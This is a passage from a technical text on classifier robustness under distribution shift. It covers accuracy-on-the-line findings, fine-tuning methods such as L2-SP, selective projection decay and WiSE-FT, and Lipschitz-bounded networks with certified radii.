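Miller and colleagues, who ran the simulation with quiet and noisy features, also trained more than 3,000 classifiers and tested them on both original and shifted data. One task was to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The shifted data for this task was CIFAR-10.2, a copy that other researchers made by collecting new images from the same archive with nearly the same procedure. Classifiers are less accurate even on careful copies. For example, a standard network scores 8 to 9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1, an earlier copy, than on the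 original.

The results fall close to a straight line if one converts each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability a:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset.

Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, this line explained 99.7 percent of the variation in converted accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. Logistic regression and large neural networks lay on the same line. The fit was almost as close for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested on a copy called ImageNet-V2.

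Miller and colleagues then varied the training settings over wide ranges. For ridge classifiers, the l2 penalty ran from 0.000001 to 10 billion. For a family of image networks, weight decay ran from 0.00001 to 100,000. They also varied the networks' depth, learning rate and momentum, tested each network after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained others on as few as 1,000 images. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. The result was the same for satellite images taken several years after the training images.

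On these shifts, weight decay helps only as far as it raises in-distribution accuracy. A penalty strong enough to lower in-distribution accuracy also lowers accuracy on the shifted data.

The evidence can't rule out small exceptions, though. The CIFAR-10.2 test set has 2,000 images, so a model's accuracy of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The fit also covers models from very poor to very good, so an overall figure of 99.7 percent could hide a gain of about a point from a well-chosen penalty.

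Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines occur. Suppose two classes have Gaussian inputs centred on μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The earlier formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier then simplifies to

Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Suppose the shift multiplies the class centres by 0.7 and moves them a distance of 0.5 in a random direction, opposite for the two classes. With very many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to any weight vector chosen without knowledge of it, so the random move has little effect and the value inside Φ falls to about 0.7 of what it was.

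With 100,000 features and σ = 1, a classifier that is 95 percent accurate before the shift will almost certainly be within about 0.1 points of 87.5 percent afterwards, whatever its weights. One that is 90 percent accurate drops to about 81.5 percent. A penalty can change the direction of the weights, but it helps after the shift only if the new direction is also more accurate before it. The earlier simulation did not follow this pattern because its features varied by very different amounts, while the noise added to each feature varied by a similar amount.

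### Effective robustness

The line gives a baseline for judging any proposed defence. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

shifted accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy),

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. A model on the line scores zero. They also defined relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a model with a defence minus that of the same model without it.

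Both must be positive for a defence to be useful, because a model can gain effective robustness by getting worse. If the 95 percent accurate classifier from the example above has its answers replaced with a coin toss for half of the inputs, its accuracy falls to 72.5 percent before the shift and 68.8 percent after it. The line predicts only 66.2 percent after the shift, so the damaged classifier has an effective robustness of about 2.5 points, although it is much less accurate than the original on both kinds of data.

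Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 included an explicit defence, such as training on worst-case or specially altered images. On most natural shifts, these defences gave little or no effective robustness. A model's resistance to worst-case pixel changes was almost uncorrelated with its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = −0.05).

The differences between neighbouring video frames are closer to the small input changes that the sensitivity inequality describes. On two video datasets, Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame in a short sequence. Models trained on worst-case pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their average relative robustness, measured against models of the same design, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between frames,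 but their lower starting accuracy more than cancelled the benefit.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best model trained this way had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on shifts between datasets. More data alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness didn't.

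In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of tests in which a classifier learns from several sources and must then classify data from a new one. Well-tuned ordinary training did at least as well as eight methods designed for that problem.

### Shifts that do not follow the line

Weight decay did move some models off the line when Miller and colleagues tested them on identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted data came from 48 cameras that were not in the training set. The researchers fine-tuned ten kinds of pretrained network with weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01.

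The networks with weight decay lay above the line for those without it, so they had positive effective robustness. However, the networks that scored best on both the old and the new cameras used no weight decay, so an engineer who selected for effective robustness would have chosen a worse classifier. For networks trained from scratch, the measurements were too imprecise to show whether weight decay had any effect.

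On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, accuracy at the original hospitals had almost no linear relationship with accuracy at a new one. Models that scored about 95 percent at the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not reduce the scatter, but varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences in staining did, and it also raised accuracy at the new hospital. Because in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide here, a well-chosen limit on the weights has more room to help.

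Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where accuracy on data like the training set rises as accuracy on shifted data falls. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that were more accurate at the original hospitals were slightly less accurate at the new one.

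The differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with an extra penalty that made each layer respond to different features. These classifiers varied much more in accuracy. Up to a point, accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one rose together. Beyond that point, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the original ones kept rising, probably because the classifiers were relying more on features specific to the original hospitals.

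Earlier studies could easily miss this downward trend. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes of retraining. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years. They cite Naganuma and colleagues, who tried a wider range of training settings than earlier studies and found more varied relationships than a single line.

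These results show that accepting lower in-distribution accuracy can sometimes raise accuracy under distribution shift, as the malware and group results also suggested. They don't show that weight decay is a good way to do this, because Teney and colleagues varied the length of training and the choice of features rather than the size of the weights.

### Why fine-tuning can lower shifted accuracy

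CLIP is a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. A CLIP model can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on ImageNet changes such a model. Besides ImageNet-V2, their shifted data included ImageNet-R, which contains artworks such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified.

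| Test data | Larger CLIP model, pretrained only | After fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6% | 65.4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data, but lowered it on the other two shifted sets, which resemble it less closely. The size of the drop depended heavily on the learning rate. For a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies up to 8 points apart on the shifted sets.

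One reason is that fine-tuning increases the weight of any feature that predicts the model's remaining errors on the new task, whether or not the feature is reliable elsewhere. A variant of the earlier ridge example shows this. The outcome equals a stable feature U with variance 1, and the shortcut is S = 2(U + noise), where the noise has variance 0.25. After the shift, S = 2(−U + noise). Suppose a pretrained model has a weight of 0.6 on U and none on S. Its predictions are too close to zero, but they do not use the shortcut, so its squared error is 0.16 both before and after the shift.

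The first step of gradient descent adds twice as much weight to S as to U because S's scale is twice as large, even though noise makes S a slightly worse predictor of the remaining error. With the step size that most reduces the training error, U's weight becomes 0.67 and S's becomes 0.14. The error before the shift falls from 0.16 to 0.02, but the error after it rises to 0.39. With unlimited data, very long training would eventually reduce S's weight to zero, but fine-tuning is usually short.

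A last layer that starts from random weights can also damage the pretrained features, because the early training steps change them to suit a layer that doesn't yet work. Wortsman and colleagues describe a remedy by Kumar and colleagues, who trained the last layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

### Penalising the distance from the starting weights

The obvious remedy is to keep the weights close to their pretrained values θ₀. In 2018, Xuhong Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed a penalty called L2-SP, which changes the training objective to

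loss(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖₂².

When θ₀ = 0, this is the ordinary l2 penalty. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) tested a version that works like true weight decay, moving the weights a small fraction of the way back to θ₀ after each training step.

Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet with L2-SP gave almost the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. With L2-SP, accuracy was 83.4 percent on ImageNet and averaged 46.1 percent across four shifted datasets, compared with 83.7 and 46.0 percent without it.

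They also tried many penalty strengths on DomainNet, which contains images of the same 345 classes in different styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches. They fine-tuned CLIP on clip art and tested it on four other styles.

| Strength of L2-SP | Distance from the starting weights | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3% | 41.8% |
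| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |

The penalty kept the weights closer to their starting values, but the best gain on other styles was 0.4 points, which may be chance. Very strong penalties ruined the classifier, probably because they also restricted its last layer, which had to learn the new classes.

Tian and colleagues blame L2-SP's use of the same penalty strength for every layer. Some layers may need to move far from their pretrained weights to fit the new task, while others should hardly move. A penalty weak enough for the first kind is too weak for the second.

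L2-SP did much better in one of their other tests, where a network outlined the objects in a photograph. It raised the score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 66.0 to 73.5 on clean images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. The large gain on clean images suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had overfitted, so L2-SP may have corrected that problem as well as protecting against the shift.

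### Limiting only some layers

Tian and colleagues' own method, selective projection decay, decides at each step which layers to pull back. For each layer it calculates

c = −g·(θ − θ₀),

where g is the gradient of the loss. The vector −g points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and θ − θ₀ is the layer's total movement so far. If c is positive, moving further away still lowers the loss, and the method leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, moving further would raise the loss, and the method pulls the layer back by the fraction

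λ · max(0, new distance − old distance) / new distance.

If a training step would increase a layer's distance from its starting weights from 0.40 to 0.50, the last factor is 0.2. Setting λ = 1 then moves the layer a fifth of the way back to its starting weights, which returns the distance to 0.40. With λ = 1.4, the value Tian and colleagues used for ImageNet, the distance becomes 0.36.

Selective decay reached 84.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 50.1 percent on the shifted datasets, 0.5 and 4.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues also fine-tuned on each of DomainNet's six styles in turn. Selective decay improved average accuracy on the other styles every time, by 1.4 to 11.6 points, while L2-SP helped slightly in four cases and hurt in two. Selective decay lowered accuracy on the training style only once, by 1.9 points.

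### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned without any extra penalty and then averaged the result with the pretrained model. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the final weights are half as far from the start as the fine-tuned ones. The averaged model is no slower than either original, and trying another α requires no retraining.

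The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, followed by average accuracy on five shifted datasets. Like CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC-L were trained on images paired with text, but ViT-H was not.

| Model | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP, larger | 76.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
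| ViT-H, trained on labelled images | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

Every model was more accurate on shifted data with averaging than with fine-tuning, by 2.3 to 9.2 points. Averaging also raised ImageNet accuracy slightly for both CLIP models and BASIC-L, but lowered it by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 points for ViT-H. In Tian and colleagues' tests, WiSE-FT lowered a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 83.7 to 80.9 percent and raised its accuracy on shifted data from 46.0 to 55.8 percent. The loss in ImageNet accuracy therefore depends on the model and its fine-tuning.

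In those tests, WiSE-FT was much more accurate than selective decay on the shifted data but less accurate on ImageNet. Combining the two methods gave 81.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 56.5 percent on the shifted data, both higher than WiSE-FT alone.

Wortsman and colleagues also tried a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, as in L2-SP. No strength of this penalty matched the best combinations of accuracy from averaging, and neither did shorter training or a lower learning rate. Only other forms of weight averaging, such as a running average kept during training, did as well.

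### A small norm or a good starting point

The two-feature example separates the effect of small weights from that of a good starting point. The table adds two fully trained models. One minimises the squared error plus the squared l2 distance of its weights from zero, and the other uses the distance from the pretrained weights instead.

| Model | Weights on U and S | Error before the shift | Error after the shift |
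|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.60 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Penalty towards zero | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| Penalty towards the pretrained weights | 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The penalty towards zero gives weights with half the l2 norm of those from the penalty towards the pretrained weights, but six times the error after the shift. The pretrained weights contain the information that the shortcut should get no weight, which is hard to learn from the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model had instead relied on the shortcut, with weights of 0 and 0.5, staying close to it would give an error of 2.78 after the shift, which is worse than shrinking the weights towards zero.

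The results for WiSE-FT also suggest an explanation based on what the pretrained model has learned rather than on small weights. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models was the same as averaging their scores. The gap between the highest and second-highest class scores was wider for the pretrained model on most shifted datasets, and wider for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. Each model therefore tended to determine the averaged prediction on the data it handled better.

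Averaging can help even when the original model performs poorly, however. Without fine-tuning, a CLIP model scored only 15.5 out of 100 on wildlife photographs from new cameras. Fine-tuning raised this to 39.9, and averaging the two models raised it to 46.1. Averaging also improved the score on the original cameras, from 52.1 to 55.8, so it may help partly by reducing overfitting.

WiSE-FT failed badly in one of Tian and colleagues' tests, which used PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. It lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 86.3 to 71.4 percent on the original kind of question, and from 62.6 to 53.5 percent on average across nine shifted datasets. Selective decay raised both accuracies by about one point compared with ordinary fine-tuning. PaliGemma was much less accurate before fine-tuning than after, and fine-tuning had improved its accuracy on every shifted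 dataset, so there was much less reason to return to the pretrained weights.

Distance from the starting weights is also too crude to explain the gains. On clip art, L2-SP and selective decay could both produce a model at a distance of 0.34. The selective decay model was more accurate both on clip art and on other styles, where it scored 45.3 percent against 41.1 percent for L2-SP. Which layers moved evidently mattered more than how far the weights moved in total.

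For large language models, the two kinds of limit often coincide. Engineers commonly fine-tune these models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Shrinking the additional weights to zero restores the pretrained model, so ordinary weight decay already pulls the model towards its starting point. Tian and colleagues compared uniform and selective decay in this setting on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, using eight tests of common-sense reasoning. Average accuracy was 74.7 percent with uniform decay and 77.8 percent with selective decay. But the training data covered all eight tests, so the gain is in-distribution. Tian and colleagues also took the figures for uniform decay from an earlier paper instead of repeating the training.

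Another approach penalises changes in what the network computes and leaves the weights free. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* used a penalty on changes in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents images. Performance improved both on the new task and outside it when the penalty covered a broad set of general images instead of only those from the new task. Unlike a penalty on the distance between weights, a penalty measured on general images can specify which old abilities the network should keep.

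## Neural networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant applies to every possible input, whereas a penalty on changes in embeddings limits what the network computes on a chosen set of images. Under the bound, a change to the input can move the scores by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the change. For a linear classifier, the constant is a norm of the weights, so penalising that norm makes the classifier more robust to bounded changes. Bounding the constant of a deep network requires controlling many layers at once. Sizes in this section are l2 norms unless stated otherwise.

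### From one layer to many

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the most that W can stretch the difference between two inputs. ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases the distance between two inputs.

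Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the separate constants. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. For K layers with ReLU between them,

Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm.

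Ordinary weight decay controls this product poorly. It shrinks the l2 norm of the weights, but the product depends only on the largest singular value in each layer. The square of the l2 norm is the sum of the squares of all the singular values. A 100 × 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 therefore has an l2 norm of 10 but never enlarges a change in its input. A matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 5 has half the l2 norm but can enlarge a change fivefold.

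The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers cancel out and the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

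Real networks show similar gaps. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports a product between 10¹² and 10²³ for image networks whose greatest measured sensitivity was below 10. The true constant may be higher than the measured value, since no measurement covers every input, but a bound of 10¹² is useless in practice.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no efficient general method is known. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) describes tighter bounds from semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that can treat all the layers together. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so the paper proposes an approximation that handles each layer separately. Most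 researchers instead design the network so that the simple product is a good bound.

### Controlling the singular values

The table shows how four methods change a matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5 when the target spectral norm is 1.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| One step of weight decay by 10 percent | 3.6, 0.9, 0.45 |
| Spectral normalisation (divide by the largest) | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
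| Capping | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 |

When a weight matrix's largest singular value exceeds the limit, spectral normalisation scales down all of its singular values, while capping reduces only those above the limit. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) approximate capping with polynomials of the weight matrix, because calculating all the singular values after every training step would be slow.

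Newhouse and colleagues also describe a case in which weight decay enforces a strict bound. Muon, a recent training method, takes steps whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, a matrix with spectral norm s has a norm of at most s(1 − λη) + η afterwards. This limit equals s when s = 1/λ, so a matrix whose norm starts below 1/λ can never exceed it. With λ = 0.1, the norm stays at or below 10. Adam's steps have no such limit on their spectral norm. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, they found that Muon reached a given loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW, the version of Adam with true weight decay.

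Orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, avoid the looseness in the example above, because no layer shrinks a change that another layer enlarges. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain them:

- A penalty proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero only for an orthogonal matrix. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so it brings the weights close to orthogonal without guaranteeing a bound.
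- A formula that turns any matrix of trainable numbers into an orthogonal one. In two dimensions, for example, a common formula turns the numbers into an angle and rotates the input by that angle.
- Training steps that move from one orthogonal matrix directly to another, so the bound holds throughout training.

### The certified radius

A known constant gives every prediction a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. Suppose the vector of class scores can move by at most L times the size of the input change. To overturn a prediction, the leading score must fall or a rival's must rise until they meet. The most efficient way is to do both equally, which closes the gap by √2 for each unit that the score vector moves. The radius is therefore

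(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a photograph the scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "ship". The gap is 0.6 and the radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. With the same scores and L = 4, the radius would be about 0.11. Multiplying the scores and L by the same number leaves the radius unchanged.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.42 could alter every value by about 0.008 (two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255) or a single value by 0.42.

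Without a known Lipschitz constant, a large gap is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction erased it. The other, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24.

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen ε.

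The certificates also depend on correct calculations. Brau and colleagues warn that the usual way of estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If each of 20 layers has a true norm of 1.1 but an estimated norm of 1.0, the radius is 6.7 times too large. Brau and colleagues also cite Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 percent of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certified percentage allowed.

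### Accuracy in 2026

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion weights, using training steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier bounded networks, LiResNet and BRONet, at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Task and network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% |
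| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, larger LipNeXt with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, LiResNet | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, BRONet with generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. For the best CIFAR-10 network, it was 68.6 percent at a radius of 72/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt on ImageNet for a radius of 1. It reached 41.0 percent ordinary accuracy and 22.4 percent certified accuracy, compared with 18.8 and 14.2 percent for LiResNet.

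On CIFAR-10, the bounded network nearly matched the 92.95 percent that an ordinary ResNet-18 scored in another paper. This comparison understates the accuracy loss, because the bounded network had 512 million weights and extra training images from a generative model. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where the fine-tuned CLIP models in the previous section scored 81.3 and 86.2 percent. Part of that gap is due to CLIP's much larger training set.

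In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks with different Lipschitz bounds and compared them with unbounded ones. The last column of the table shows accuracy under a set of strong attacks that could change each image by up to 0.5, more than three times the certified radius in the table.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
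|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 92.95% | none | 0.3% |
| Unbounded, trained on attacked images | 87.0% | none | 61.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |

The loosest bound lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by more than 32 points, even though certified accuracy was almost zero. Unless the attacks missed many weaknesses, the certificates greatly understated the network's robustness at this setting. At the other extreme, tightening the bound from 4 to 1 lowered all three accuracies.

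Training on attacked images gave about the same accuracy on unattacked images as a network bounded at L = 32, and was 20 points more accurate under attack. The bounded network's advantage is that its guarantee holds whether or not researchers have found the best attack.

Chiron and colleagues' method chooses the bound L during training by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images. It tightens the bound if the network is too confident and loosens it if the network is not confident enough. The bound settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network had 86.6 percent ordinary accuracy and 34.5 percent certified accuracy. A different setting of the training loss gave 76.9 percent ordinary accuracy and 63.1 percent certified accuracy. The method thus selects one compromise between the two accuracies using held-out images from the training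 source, which contain no information about how large a future shift will be.

### Why bounded networks lose accuracy

A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant can still be accurate. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that if a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, dividing all its scores by L gives a constant of 1 without changing any decision. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to fit random labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and it reached 99.96 percent training accuracy. Such a network can evidently represent very complicated decision boundaries.

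They blame the loss function for much of the lost accuracy. For two classes, the logistic loss with a scale τ is

log(1 + exp(−τ · y·f(x))).

In an unbounded network, τ hardly matters because the scores can grow without limit. Bounding the Lipschitz constant limits the scores, and with a small τ the loss is almost a straight line over their range. Enlarging a margin that is already safe then reduces the loss as much as correcting an error does.

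To illustrate the effect in one dimension, suppose 45 percent of the examples are at x = 0 with label −1, 5 percent at x = 1 with label +1, 5 percent at x = 9 with label −1, and 45 percent at x = 10 with label +1. The score may change by at most 1 per unit of x.

| Loss scale | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 9 | Score at x = 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | −2.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 2.34 | 90% |
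| τ = 10 | −0.61 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.61 | 100% |

With τ = 1, the best bounded score misclassifies both small groups because doing so allows larger margins on the big ones. Once τ exceeds about 2.8, the classifier gets every example right, but the common examples become less protected. For a single score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is the score's absolute value, and for the common examples it falls from 2.34 to 0.61 as τ rises from 1 to 10. A small τ therefore sacrifices rare examples for wider protection of common ones, much as strong penalties on the average loss did in Waterbirds.

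After adjusting the loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10 with a small bounded network. The figures from Chiron and colleagues support the explanation, because raising L has the same effect on the loss as raising τ. Raising L from 1 to 128 recovered 25 of the 30 points lost to the tightest bound. The rest may come from differences in architecture and training.

Despite this argument, there is still a tradeoff between accuracy and certified radius. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves both its accuracy and its tiny certified radii unchanged. To get useful radii, the network must be trained to keep its decision boundary away from the images, which is harder than only classifying them correctly.

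### Penalties on sensitivity near the training data

Some methods penalise sensitivity directly instead of restricting the product of spectral norms. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value, and its spectral norm at an image measures how sensitive the network is to very small changes to that image. A Jacobian penalty adds the size of this table, averaged over the training images, to the loss. This avoids the looseness of the product bound but does not guarantee a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a network can be flat at every training image and steep between them.

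Khan, Gehring and Paaßen used a related penalty, based on random noise, in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). Their network converts an image into an embedding, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest prototype, which is a typical example of the class. During training, they made a slightly noisy copy of each image and penalised the network if the two embeddings were further apart than 0.032 times the distance between the images. They varied the weight of this penalty on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

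| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, penalty weight 1 | Ordinary accuracy, penalty weight 100 | Noisy pairs over the limit, from weight 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 98.1% | 87% to 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 67.0% | 100% to 40% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 30.7% | 98% to 13% |

The accuracy loss was 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Part of the Imagenette loss may be due to unfinished training, because the penalised networks learned more slowly there and all networks trained for 50 passes through the data. Even the strongest penalty left many pairs over the limit. A network that met the limit on every noisy pair would still have no certificate, since random noise rarely points in the worst direction.

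A low limit on the embedding network's Lipschitz constant also guarantees little on its own, because shrinking all the embeddings, including those of the prototypes, lowers the constant without changing any decision. The toy spam filter's weights had the same problem.

With a penalty weight of 10, the gains also depended on the dataset. On MNIST, the average change needed to fool the prototype classifier rose from 1.57 to 2.93, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average change stayed at 0.194 and ordinary accuracy fell by 2.7 points, although the penalised classifier did better against two other kinds of attack.

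### Transformers

Transformers are harder to bound because standard attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that this is because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The function x² has the same problem, since its slope grows without limit as x grows.

Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention mechanism and capped the weight matrices throughout training. A language model with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an unbounded model. To match the unbounded model's accuracy, they had to loosen the limits until the bound on the constant reached 10²⁶⁴.

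That number is almost useless for predicting how the model behaves. On one large batch of text, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unbounded model. Limiting the weights kept activations small, which may make training more stable and allow more efficient low-precision arithmetic, but it gave no usable certificate.

The bound was more informative in small image networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two networks that were both about 45 percent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger. Because the two had similar accuracy on ordinary images, a difference in ordinary performance doesn't explain this result.

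### Blur, weather and new cameras

If every image in use lies within ε of an ordinary test image with the same label, accuracy under distribution shift can't be lower than certified accuracy at ε. Few natural changes are that small. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 is a change of size 5.5, or 39 times the radius of 36/255. For a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, the same brightening has a size of 39, far beyond even a radius of 1. Photos from a new camera usually show different scenes, so there is no original image to measure the distance from.

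A network may handle changes much larger than its certified radius, because natural changes rarely point in the worst direction. Suppose a linear classifier has a constant of 1 and a gap of 0.6 between two classes, as in the cat example. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of the 3,072 values has a total size of about 5.5, thirteen times the certified radius. But most of its effects cancel, and the resulting change in the gap has a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so the noise would reverse the order of the two classes less than once in 80,000 tries.

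For a nonlinear network, the Lipschitz constant similarly limits how much the gap varies from one noisy copy to another. Noise can also shift the average gap, and the constant allows that shift to be much larger than this variation. Fog or a colour cast pushes many pixels in the same direction, so its effects need not cancel. The network's accuracy then depends on how it responds to that particular pattern, which the constant doesn't describe because it is set by the worst direction.

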